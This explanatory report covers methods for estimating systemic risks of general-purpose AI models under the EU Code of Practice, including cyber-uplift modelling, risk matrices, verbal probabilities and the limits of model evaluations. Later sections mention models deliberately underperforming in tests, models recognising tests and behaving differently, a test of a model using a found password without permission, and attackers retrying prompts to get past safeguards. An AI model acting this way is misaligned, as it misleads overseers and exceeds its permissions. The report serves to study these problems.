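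4. Select indicators, meaning measurable signs of what a model can do. They mainly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, because these are cheap and repeatable. A suitable benchmark is relevant to the step, accepted by other researchers, and hard enough that the best models still fail much of it.
5. Map the indicators to the parameters. Experts look at about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task they answer the question: if this were the hardest task a model could reliably solve, what value would the parameter have? The differences from the baseline are the uplift.
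6. Aggregate the answers into a total, with a range.

The fifth step depends on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements where data are lacking. The nuclear industry also uses it. Murray and colleagues follow a protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons as a group, then answer again alone, and the analysts combine the second answers. For each parameter, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a percentage confidence that the truth lies between them. People tend to choose ranges that are too narrow, and stating the confidence separately is meant to reduce this error. If an expert is only 60% confident in a range, the analysts widen it for the calculation.

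They also tested the review of the baseline by secretly replacing three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and sending the set to one of their expert reviewers, who objected to all three replacements. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer and concerns past attacks, where experts have something to compare the figures with.

### What simulation adds

Suppose the experts in the invented example are unsure about three of the values that apply with the model. They estimate 4 to 10 attempts per group (most likely 6), a probability of 0.3 to 0.7 for the last step (most likely 0.5), and damage of EUR 0.5 million to EUR 10 million (most likely EUR 2 million). The expected damage is EUR 6 million a year if all three values are at their lowest and EUR 700 million a year if all three are at their highest. This range is too wide to be of much use, and the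 three values would seldom all be extreme at once.

A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this. A computer draws a value for each parameter, more often near the most likely value, then calculates the damage, and repeats the process thousands of times. For quantities such as attempts or damage, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the same distribution describes all three uncertain values here, and the draws are independent, about nine in ten runs give damage between EUR 28 million and EUR 205 million.

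The average over all runs is about EUR 98 million, and about 70% of runs exceed the EUR 60 million in the table. This is because damage can be EUR 8 million above its most likely value but only EUR 1.5 million below it. A provider that multiplied only the most likely values would therefore underestimate the average by more than a third.

Murray and colleagues simulate only epistemic uncertainty, so the range shows how unsure the experts are about the expected damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. From such a model, they can conclude with, say, 90% confidence that the expected damage exceeds a certain sum, but they cannot calculate how likely next year's actual damage is to exceed it.

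This matters most when rare attacks cause enormous damage. Suppose that, on top of the EUR 60 million, one successful attack in a thousand causes EUR 5 billion of damage. With 30 successes a year, the chance of such an attack in any year is about 3%, which adds EUR 150 million to the expected annual damage. An expert who thinks of a typical attack could easily leave this out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling them separately.

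### Nine models of cyber-attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios and measures harm in US dollars per year. It rates attackers on a five-level scale, from hobbyists (level 1) to the most capable states (level 5). It divides each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics, such as gaining access and moving through a network.

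The indicators were two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The baseline was compared with two levels of AI. The first was the best available in October 2025, when the leading models solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical model that solves every task in both benchmarks.

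The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine estimated the uplift for one scenario, in which criminals extort small companies. The scenario had ten parameters and five difficulty levels, so each expert had to make up to 50 estimates per round, with ranges and reasons. To reduce this work, the researchers left out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. For the other eight scenarios, they simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five different specialists and having it answer as each of them. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

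| Scenario | Attacker level | Expected damage with the AI of October 2025, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and payment fraud | 1 | Higher (largest increase) |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing passwords for sale | 2 | Higher |
| Overloading a company's servers | 3 | Higher |
| Extortion of small companies | 3 | Higher |
| Extortion of large companies | 3 | Lower |
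| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
| State espionage | 5 | Lower |

Damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and higher still with the hypothetical model. The seven are not a fair sample of cyber-attacks, because the researchers selected only scenarios where they expected AI to make a difference. The decreases in the other two scenarios are also doubtful. According to the simulated experts, current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which by itself lowers the average of a lopsided estimate.

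Murray and colleagues divide the increase into "volume uplift", the growth in the number of attempts, and "efficacy uplift", the growth in the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the invented example these are 1.5 and 2, which multiply to 3. The researchers calculate each cause's share of the increase using logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The extra attempts account for log 1.5 / log 3, or 37%, of the increase, and the better last step for 63%. In the nine real models, no single factor stood out. Attempts per attacker were never the largest cause, partly because, as the simulated experts argued, more attempts also bring a higher risk of arrest.

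Two pairs of scenarios test whether AI lowers the barriers to entry, which is part of the Code's definition of cyber offence. In each pair, attackers of the same level face a small target in one scenario and a large target in the other. AI increased the number of groups extorting small companies but hardly changed the number extorting large ones. For infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more for large facilities, while successful attacks grew more for small ones. The study draws no firm conclusion from this, which seems right because most of the figures come from simulated experts.

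### Broad bands for many risks

Murray and colleagues examine a few scenarios in detail, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues try to miss as few risks as possible. Assessors using this second method systematically consider what harm could result from a model's capabilities, its specialised knowledge and the tools it can use, including indirect harm to institutions and society. They then trace how each of these could lead to the harm and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

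Murray and colleagues summarise their suggested formula as the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if somebody does. They consider exact probabilities unrealistic for events without a history, so they use wide bands that typically span an order of magnitude, such as from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Suppose tests have shown that the capability exists, the probability of misuse is between 1 in 10 and 1, and the probability of harm is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The result is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. An assessor could not justify using this range to choose between two similar safeguards, but could use it to decide which of 30 risks to study first.

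Murray and colleagues object that the broad search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, but their own nine models cover only part of cyber offence and do not give its total risk. They believe the six steps would also work for the Code's other three fixed risks, but they have tested the steps in depth only on cyber-attacks, and loss of control has no baseline without AI for comparison. They do not claim that the steps work for bias or labour-market effects, where harm does not follow from a short sequence of events. A provider could reasonably use the broad bands to select risks and the six steps to examine the most serious ones.

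### Dependence and missing scenarios

The steps of an attack are rarely independent, because the same skills help with all of them. Suppose half of the 50 invented groups are skilled, with success probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for the three steps, and the other half are unskilled, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages for the steps are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, and multiplying them gives 5%. But skilled groups succeed in 19.2% of attempts and unskilled groups in 0.4%, so the true average is 9.8%. The baseline damage is then EUR 39 million instead of EUR 20 million.

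Murray and colleagues avoid this error by asking experts for the probability of each step among attackers who have completed the one before. This only works if the experts picture those more able attackers. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more criminals will presumably try, but the models treat the chance of success and the number of attackers separately. They also leave out what attackers learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues point out that a gang's 101st phishing attempt benefits from the previous 100, so treating the attempts as independent underestimates the chance that one eventually succeeds.

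If testers fail to bring out a model's full capability, or the model deliberately underperforms, the estimates based on its test results will be too low in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect that in a larger set of models this possibility would outweigh every other uncertainty. Simulation doesn't reveal this error unless analysts include it.

Missing scenarios also make the total too low. The selection favours attacks that were common in the past, and the formulas set the probability of success by any unlisted route to zero. Multiplying a baseline also doesn't work for new kinds of attack. If no amateurs attack uranium plants today, the baseline is zero, and any multiple of it is also zero, even if a model makes such attacks possible. The analyst has to estimate the new number directly, with no past frequency as a guide.

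The absence of past events can sometimes provide information. If there has been no attack of a certain kind for 20 years, the average rate is unlikely to exceed about 0.15 a year, since a rate that high would produce at least one attack in 20 years with 95% probability. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound of this sort. But the bound applies to years without the new model, so it limits the baseline and provides little information about the uplift.

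### From benchmarks and experts to real attacks

The cyber models are weakest where they infer a criminal's success from a benchmark score. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet the largest increase appeared in the phishing scenario. The simulated experts justified this increase by citing current AI models' ability to write personal messages and collect information about victims, which has little to do with solving hacking puzzles. Even for technical steps, how the scores relate to real attacks is a matter of judgement. The cyber models also leave out new defences, on the grounds that attackers usually adopt AI faster. If defenders catch up, the estimates will be too high.

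The nine human experts' answers in the cyber study by Murray and colleagues give some idea of how good the judgements are. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has reason to be less sure and give a wider range. The researchers measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, with 1 as a perfect match. The values ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower. The experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

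The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the calculation multiplies the factors, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also sometimes assigned less uplift to a harder task than to an easier one, which is inconsistent because they had been told that the model could solve both. If the human experts are more accurate, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

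Humans and simulations could agree and both be wrong. Checking their estimates requires comparing them with what later happened, and there is hardly any such record for the harm that AI adds. The models also keep changing. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and less than a year and a half later Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. The Code requires a provider's safety margin to account for the historical accuracy of similar assessments. Providers have almost no such history for estimates of uplift, so they would need a wide margin for that reason alone.

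### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics can object that "EUR 60 million" looks like a measurement but is based on a series of guesses. Touzet and colleagues favour calculation but accept part of this objection. They do not claim that numerical estimates are more accurate than verbal ones, and they warn of quantitative bias, the tendency to give numbers too much weight because they look exact. Murray and colleagues currently advise against basing decisions on the exact figures from their cyber models.

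The main argument for numerical estimates is that others can check their explicit assumptions. When two assessors call a risk "moderate" and "high", it is hard to tell what they disagree about. If they instead put the probability of the last step of the invented attack at 0.3 and 0.5, they get estimates of EUR 36 million and EUR 60 million, and they know which step to test. Numerical predictions can also turn out to be wrong. One of the cyber models predicts that extortion attacks per group will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench, by enough for security companies to notice. If they see no rise, the model needs correcting. But this check would be slow and imperfect, because attackers, defenders and AI models all change at the same time.

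This is a strong argument for doing the calculation, though less so for trusting the total. Comparisons are often more reliable than totals because some errors cancel out. If there are 150 criminal groups instead of 50, both totals in the example are too low by a factor of three, but the model still triples the damage. A provider can therefore use a rough calculation to decide which step to defend first. To compare the damage with a fixed limit, the provider needs the total, and should report it as a range as wide as the evidence requires.

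Even industries with good failure data do not rely on calculated probabilities alone. Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that each also sets fixed requirements for certain unacceptable events, which a system must meet however unlikely those events seem. Developers of AI models can't yet offer strong guarantees of this kind, because a model's inner workings are produced by training rather than designed part by part. The safety argument for an AI model therefore depends more on estimated probabilities than the argument for a reactor does, even though the data behind those estimates are much poorer.

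## When is a qualitative rating adequate?

A provider that signs the Code can state its risk estimates in words. Measure 3.4, as drafted by Samwald and colleagues, allows a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, and the estimate can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code gives three examples:

- a qualitative score, such as "moderate" or "critical"
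- a qualitative matrix, such as "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high"
- a quantitative matrix, such as "X-Y%" x "X-Y EUR damage"

Two of the three formats contain no numbers. The estimation method must still be state of the art, so a provider has more freedom over the format than over the method. A rating of "moderate" can summarise a scenario-by-scenario calculation, like those of Murray and colleagues, or one employee's impression, and a reader can't tell which from the word alone.

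Measure 3.4 doesn't define the three kinds of estimate, but the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* shows how they differ for accidents. A qualitative scale uses words such as "catastrophic". A semi-quantitative scale describes each level with a concrete example, such as an accident likely to happen once a year at one site, or a single death. A quantitative scale uses numerical ranges, such as a yearly probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

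Other organisations use "semi-quantitative" for ranks, say from 1 to 5, which they then multiply. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists multiplying ranks among 24 problems with risk matrices. Ranks show only an order. For example, if severity rank 2 stands for EUR 10 million of damage and rank 4 for EUR 1 billion, the rank doubles while the damage grows a hundredfold.

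### How a risk matrix works, and how it fails

To build a risk matrix, an assessor divides probability and severity into bands, draws a grid and gives each cell a rating. The matrix below splits probability at 10% and 50%, and severity at EUR 10 million and EUR 1 billion. Its ratings are invented.

| Probability in a year | Below EUR 10 million | EUR 10 million to 1 billion | Above EUR 1 billion |
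|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Moderate | High | Critical |
| 10% to 50% | Low | Moderate | High |
| Below 10% | Low | Low | Moderate |

A risk with an 11% probability and damage of EUR 11 million falls in the middle cell and rates "moderate", while a risk with a 9% probability and damage of EUR 900 million rates only "low". The expected loss from the "low" risk is EUR 81 million, about 67 times the EUR 1.21 million expected from the "moderate" one.

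Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such errors follow from the mathematics of matrices. A matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one, and it can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls range compression. For example, the middle cell above covers expected losses from EUR 1 million (10% of EUR 10 million) to EUR 500 million (50% of EUR 1 billion).

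Typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. In a matrix with two bands on each axis, for example, a risk in the high-high cell is certainly larger than one in the low-low cell, but any other comparison depends on where the risks lie within their cells. If risks are spread evenly over the four cells, only one random pair in eight consists of a high-high and a low-low risk.

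The results are worst when likely harms tend to be small and rare harms large. As the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in its account of Cox's article, this pattern is common, and ranking risks at random can then work better than using the matrix. Suppose a matrix has only two bands per axis, split at 50% and EUR 50 million:

| Risk | Probability | Damage | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
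| A | 70% | EUR 5 million | Medium (high, low) | EUR 3.5 million |
| B | 10% | EUR 65 million | Medium (low, high) | EUR 6.5 million |
| C | 40% | EUR 35 million | Low (low, low) | EUR 14 million |

The matrix gives its lowest rating to the largest risk. Harms from AI models probably follow a similar pattern, since fraudulent emails are frequent and mostly cause small losses, while a biological weapons attack would be rare but could kill many people.

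Cox also warns against using the categories to allocate money for safeguards. Suppose an attack rated on the three-by-three matrix would cause EUR 500 million of damage. A safeguard that cuts its probability from 49% to 11% lowers the expected loss by EUR 190 million but leaves the rating at "moderate". A second safeguard that cuts the probability from 11% to 9% lowers the expected loss by only EUR 10 million but improves the rating to "low". A provider seeking a better rating would therefore choose the second safeguard, even though the first reduces the expected loss far more.

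The inputs are partly subjective too. If most attacks cost EUR 2 million but one in a thousand costs EUR 5 billion, assessors can reasonably disagree about which severity band applies.

Cox concludes that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them. Krisper would avoid matrices and quantify the risk fully. Krisper is right when a provider has usable numbers for both axes, because the provider would lose information by converting them to bands. Without them, full quantification isn't possible, and improving the bands is more practical. The New Zealand Government's *Using risk scales and matrices*, written for managers of information systems, says that the lowest probability on the scale must be acceptable even for the highest impact. A bottom band of "below 10%" fails this test for a mass-casualty attack, because it covers both a one in eleven chance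 and a one in a million chance.

### What readers understand by "unlikely"

Readers of a qualitative matrix may also disagree about what its words mean. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how members of the public interpret probability words in medical information. On average, people took "unlikely" to mean about an 18% chance, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 85%.

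An official definition did not help readers who couldn't see it. The European Commission's guidelines for medicine leaflets define a "rare" side effect as one with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%. Readers took the word to mean about 10% on average, at least a hundred times too high. In two studies with 1,053 participants, about 70% of answers fell outside the official range for the word.

The AI Office's staff know more about risk than the average patient, but expertise may not solve the problem. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser et al., 2019) cites research in which weather forecasters, who had learned to link particular phrases to particular numbers, still varied just as much when the context changed. Official scales also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66 to 90% for EFSA, 66 to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change,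 60 to 90% for NATO and 55 to 80% for US intelligence agencies.

The usual remedy is to tie each word to a range of probabilities, and Wintle and colleagues tested how best to present the ranges. They showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports, each with a phrase such as "very unlikely", and asked what range of probabilities the writer meant. They then measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20%. An answer of 1 to 15% shares 10 of the 19 percentage points the two ranges cover together, an overlap of 53%.

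| How readers could see the official range | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% |
| By moving the mouse over the phrase | 40% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people who had the link clicked on it. A provider that defines "unlikely" once in a glossary should therefore expect little benefit, and would do better to print the probability range beside the word every time. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* also reports that a separate conversion table reduces inconsistency only slightly. Even when the range appeared in brackets beside the word, a third of the combined range was not shared, and people read "unlikely" less consistently than any other phrase.

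Assessors sometimes prefer words because numbers can make their judgements look more precise than they are. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose director asked analysts to add figures such as "1/10" to their phrases. The analysts resisted for this reason, but they got used to adding the figures over the eight years of the trial, and the figures drew more attention to the judgements they were making.

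### Harms without a common unit

These problems are reasons to use numbers instead of qualitative ratings where numbers are available. The case for qualitative ratings is strongest for harms to fundamental rights and democratic processes. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) examines how such harms fit a definition of risk based on probability and severity. It covers the Act's risk-based approach to AI systems, which sorts them into prohibited, high-risk and minimal-risk categories, but does not deal with general-purpose models as such.

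Severity is the harder part to measure. Privacy harms are often invisible, because the damage may consist of losing control over personal information or keeping quiet for fear of being watched. The same interference can matter more to one person than to another. An AI system may also affect millions of people in ways that nobody can trace. Above all, there is no common unit of severity. Money can measure harm to the right to property, but not to freedom of expression or the rule of law. In its impact assessment for the Act, the European Commission said that it could not put a monetary value on the effects on fundamental rights.

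Courts sometimes put a price on a violation, but one person's compensation can't be scaled up to measure harm to a society. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay EUR 400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country. If a model sent manipulative messages to a million voters, multiplying that award by a million would give EUR 400 million, which would leave out the harm to everyone else who has to live with the election result.

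Gasiola and colleagues propose ranking the severity of such harms instead. When a court decides that data protection outweighs the freedom to conduct a business in a particular case, it ranks the two interests, and many such decisions together begin to form a scale. This answers the objection that harms to rights can't be compared, but the scale is still ordinal, so Krisper's warning applies. An assessor can say that one interference is worse than another, but can't multiply its rank by a probability and treat the result as an expected loss.

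A second argument for qualitative ratings is that some events have never happened, so estimates of their probability depend on the statistical method. For the kind of attack discussed earlier, which nobody has carried out for 20 years, Gasiola and colleagues note that a frequentist, who derives probabilities from observed frequencies, may put the probability at zero. A Bayesian starts with a prior, an initial judgement of which probabilities are plausible, and updates it with the same data. If all yearly probabilities seemed equally plausible at the start, 20 years without an attack give an estimate of 1 in 22, or 4.5%.

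This argument is weaker than the one about units. Missing frequencies are a reason to give a wide range, and experts can usually say whether they mean closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. Writing "unlikely" instead hides the width of the range without reducing the uncertainty. For many harms to rights, the best format is therefore a rough numerical range for probability and a verbal description of severity.

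### Severity first

Gasiola and colleagues interpret the Act's approach to AI systems as two successive acts of balancing.

1. Weigh the possible harm to rights, health and safety against the purpose of the system. The result is the risk that would exist without regulation. The Act bans emotion recognition at work, for example, but permits it for medical or safety reasons, because these purposes can justify an interference that others can't.
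2. Weigh the reduction in risk that regulation would bring against its burden on providers, users of the system and regulators. Depending on the result, the law prohibits the system, imposes requirements or leaves it alone.

Expected loss is part of this balancing, but they argue that it can't decide the classification alone, since a very severe harm with a tiny probability can have a low expected loss. They think the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which the assessor sets a severity threshold and examines probability only for harms above it. They cite the ban on real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, which applies, with exceptions, however likely harm is in a given case. The Act also lists high-risk uses by the severity of their possible effects, and only then lets a provider show that its own system poses no significant risk.

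The order of the two steps changes the result. In the earlier example, one risk is an 11% chance of losing EUR 11 million and the other is a 9% chance of losing EUR 900 million. An assessor who first discards everything below EUR 100 million keeps the larger risk, while one who first discards everything below 10% keeps the smaller.

Severity-first assessment can miss small harms that add up. Gasiola and colleagues themselves give the example of social media posts that each slightly affect a user's mental health. If the assessor judges severity per post or per person, the harm falls below the threshold and nobody estimates how often it occurs. The threshold has to apply to the total harm across everyone affected.

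### "Risk hacking"

Gasiola and colleagues warn that if providers choose the method, they can engage in "risk hacking" by choosing the interpretation that makes their risk look small. One way is to report the probability of a convenient event. Suppose one in a million conversations with a chatbot leads to serious harm, and users hold 100 million conversations a year. The provider can truthfully report a probability of 0.0001% per conversation, although it should expect 100 cases of serious harm a year.

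Another way for a provider to lower its risk estimate is to collect less data. If it adopts the frequentist view of probability and never looks for a harm, it will observe no cases and can report a probability of zero. It can also choose the lower end of an uncertain range. Gasiola and colleagues recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations of probability, since no single one suits every case.

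For AI systems, risk hacking can earn the provider a lower classification with fewer duties. A general-purpose model is classified mainly by its capabilities, so a low risk estimate helps the provider less at that stage. The incentive returns when the provider decides which risks from its open search count as systemic and whether a risk is acceptable. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for giving too little guidance on how to turn its requirements into a working risk management system, which leaves many such choices to the provider.

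*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these choices matter. It groups 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four fixed risks and scores 18 models. Using worst-case results instead of averages lowered the scores by 14 to 37 points. Both methods are defensible, because the average describes typical behaviour and the worst case is closer to what an attacker would look for. But a provider that chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the rating it prefers.

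The Code makes this harder but does not prevent it. The Model Report must justify the risk estimates and include all relevant test results, an account of how the provider scored the tests, and random samples of inputs and outputs. The AI Office can therefore recalculate a score based on tests, but would find it much harder to notice harms the provider never looked for.

Other parts of the argument apply less fully to general-purpose models. These models fall under the same definition of risk and raise the same problem of units, but the first act of balancing needs an intended purpose, which they lack. The severity-first approach has a rough parallel in the Code's four fixed risks, which signatories must analyse however improbable they seem. It would filter out less in the open search, because a general-purpose model has so many uses that an assessor can describe a catastrophic scenario for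 almost any type of risk.

The Code also limits where providers can rely on qualitative ratings. For the four fixed risks, they must define measurable risk tiers based at least on capabilities. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Providers therefore have the most freedom to use qualitative ratings for harms to fundamental rights, where such ratings are best justified because there is no unit of measurement. Hacker and colleagues see a gap in the fixed list's coverage of these harms, finding only a very limited reference to fundamental rights, under harmful manipulation.

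### What makes a rating in words informative

A qualitative rating is enough when no plausible number would change the decision. If a model fails even the easiest tasks that an attack would require, the AI Office learns nearly as much from a rating of "low" as it would from a calculation. In all other cases, a qualitative rating is informative only under certain conditions.

The provider has to define the levels before it assesses the model. The definitions should describe outcomes that two assessors would recognise independently, and state the period they cover. The following invented scale for election manipulation describes severity in words and gives probability in numbers, for the first year after release.

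| Severity | Definition | Probability below 1% | Probability of 1% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | False messages spread, but corrections reach most voters before the vote | Monitor | Monitor and publish cases |
| Serious | Authorities have to repeat a local election | Monitor and publish cases | Restrict mass messaging |
| Critical | A large part of the public rejects a national result because of manipulation | Restrict mass messaging | Do not release |

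This is still a matrix, so a risk of 0.9% and one of 1.1% can lead to different decisions. The provider should report the estimated range as well as the cell, so that the AI Office can see when a risk is close to a boundary.

The provider also has to state its evidence. For the election example, this could include trials of how far the model's messages change people's opinions, records of past campaigns, and interviews with election officials. The Code lists interviews, surveys and community consultations as possible sources, including for evidence of effects on vulnerable groups. Outsiders who can see the evidence can challenge the rating even if it contains no calculation.

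Confidence differs from probability, so the provider should state it separately. Two assessors can both call an event "unlikely (10 to 33%)" when one is relying on several large trials and the other on an afternoon's discussion. The provider should say how good the evidence is, how far its experts disagree, and what finding would change the risk level.

Finally, each level needs a consequence that the provider fixes in advance. Otherwise, the provider can rate a risk "critical" and then decide that critical risks are acceptable. For risk tiers, the Code requires the Framework to outline which safety and security measures the provider would need once a model reaches each tier. A provider that uses other criteria for harms to rights could attach consequences in the same way, as in the right-hand columns of the table.

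## What do tests of a model show about risk?

When a provider rates a risk such as cyber offence, much of its evidence comes from model evaluations. These test what a model can do, such as write and run computer code, what it tends to do, and what it causes. Measure 3.2 of the Code (Samwald et al.) calls these capabilities, propensities and effects, and adds affordances, such as the model's access to tools.

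- To test a capability, testers give the model 100 simulated company networks and count how many it breaks into.
- To test a propensity, they ask it to repair a network, leave an administrator's password where it can find it, and count how often it uses the password without permission.
- To test an effect, they compare people who have the model with people who don't, and measure how many more networks the first group breaks into.

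Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should focus on effects, particularly how much a model increases a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow.

None of these results is a probability of harm. If the model breaks into 60 of the 100 networks, the risk still depends on how many criminals try, whether the model's safeguards stop them, and whether real defenders notice. If it misuses the password in 2 of 100 repairs, that rate applies only where the model can find a password. If it can find one in 1 of every 10,000 real repairs, it would misuse a password about twice in a million repairs. Even the measured effect comes from volunteers attacking simulated networks. Each figure can inform only one or two steps of a risk model like those of Murray and colleagues.

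### The Code's standard of rigour

Appendix 3 of the Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour" in the evaluations for a full risk assessment, but not in the lighter tests that providers run between full assessments. Rigour has three parts.

Internal validity means the result is as accurate as possible within the test. A score lacks internal validity if the model saw the answers during training, or if a software bug marks correct solutions as wrong. The Code suggests large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and reading through what the model did.

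External validity means that a test's result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. Providers can support it by documenting how the test differs from the real world, for instance by noting that nobody was defending the simulated networks.

Reproducibility means that other researchers get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A provider can show this by having a third party repeat the test, or by giving the AI Office what it needs to repeat it.

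A test can have some of these qualities without others. For example, a multiple-choice exam in virology may be accurate and easy to repeat but show little about whether a beginner with the model's help could grow a virus in a laboratory.

The appendix also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full capability. Testers can train the model further for the task, or give it more computing time per answer, better tools, or "scaffolding" (software that lets it plan and act in several steps). At a minimum, they must match what the attackers in the provider's risk scenarios could do, and give the model tools and software equivalent to those its ordinary users are likely to have.

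Allowing several attempts can greatly raise a model's score. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The 67% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can check whether a break-in worked. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the elicitation that eight developers reported with the Code's requirements. It found some reporting of such settings, including results over five attempts in CBRN tests and flexible limits on output length in cyber tests.

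Safeguards can also hide a capability. If a model refuses nine out of ten hacking tasks, its score is low even if it could have solved them all. Under the Code, evaluation teams therefore get access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and engineering support to find refusals and bugs that lower the score. The Code mentions 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Providers must test the safeguards separately, and the amount of testing depends on how much the release decision relies on them.

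Elicitation can show that a model has a capability, but it can never prove that the capability is absent. If the model fails, the testers know only that they did not bring the capability out with the tools and time they had.

### What 300 clean runs prove

The size of a test limits what it can show about rare dangerous behaviour. Suppose testers run a model 300 times on requests drawn at random from those it will receive in real use, and no run ends in a dangerous outcome. If the runs are independent and each has probability p of a dangerous outcome, the probability of 300 runs without one is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.99%.

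Statisticians call this figure a 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, at least 95 out of 100 such tests would turn up a dangerous outcome. The test can't distinguish a true rate of zero from one just under 1%, which would mean nearly 10,000 dangerous outcomes in a million comparable uses.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives almost the same bound, so a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 clean runs, and a bound of one in a million requires 3 million. A true rate of one in 10,000 would go unnoticed in 97% of tests with 300 runs, but it would still produce about 100 dangerous outcomes in a million uses. The bound also doesn't account for severity, and one usable plan for a biological attack could be catastrophic in a way that a hundred insulting replies would not.

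Even this weak bound rests on assumptions that tests of AI models often violate. If the scoring software misses half of the dangerous outcomes, the bound doubles to about 2%. If the testers ran only 30 different prompts ten times each, the runs are not independent. In the extreme case, where the outcome depends entirely on the prompt, the repetitions add no information. The test is then only as informative as 30 runs, and up to 9.5% of prompts could be dangerous.

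Attackers also search deliberately for requests that get past safeguards. If a safeguard fails in 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Once one attacker finds a wording that reliably works, others can copy it, and the average failure rate from the test no longer applies to them. For this reason, the Code requires providers to test safeguards under adversarial pressure, and to take into account past circumvention and the probability that the safeguards will become less effective. Red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, imitates part of this search, but a small team working for a few weeks will try fewer approaches than thousands of users over a year.

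Conditions of use also change after testing, as users connect the model to new tools. The AI Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, states that a model's full range of capabilities could be better understood once it is on the market. This is one reason the Code also requires monitoring after release.

### Models that recognise a test

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. This is doubtful if the model can tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models often can. The benchmark measures how reliably a model recognises tests when given transcripts of both tests and real use.

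Recognition rates are hard to measure. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in results came from the choice of which model produced the transcripts of real use, which is unrelated to the model under test. That choice could change the ranking of the models. Some instructions that produced good recognition in one model left others performing close to chance. A single recognition rate for a model therefore needs as much caution as any other test score.

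A model's recognising a test is a problem only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that manipulating a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added remarks about being tested to the written reasoning of several openly available models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

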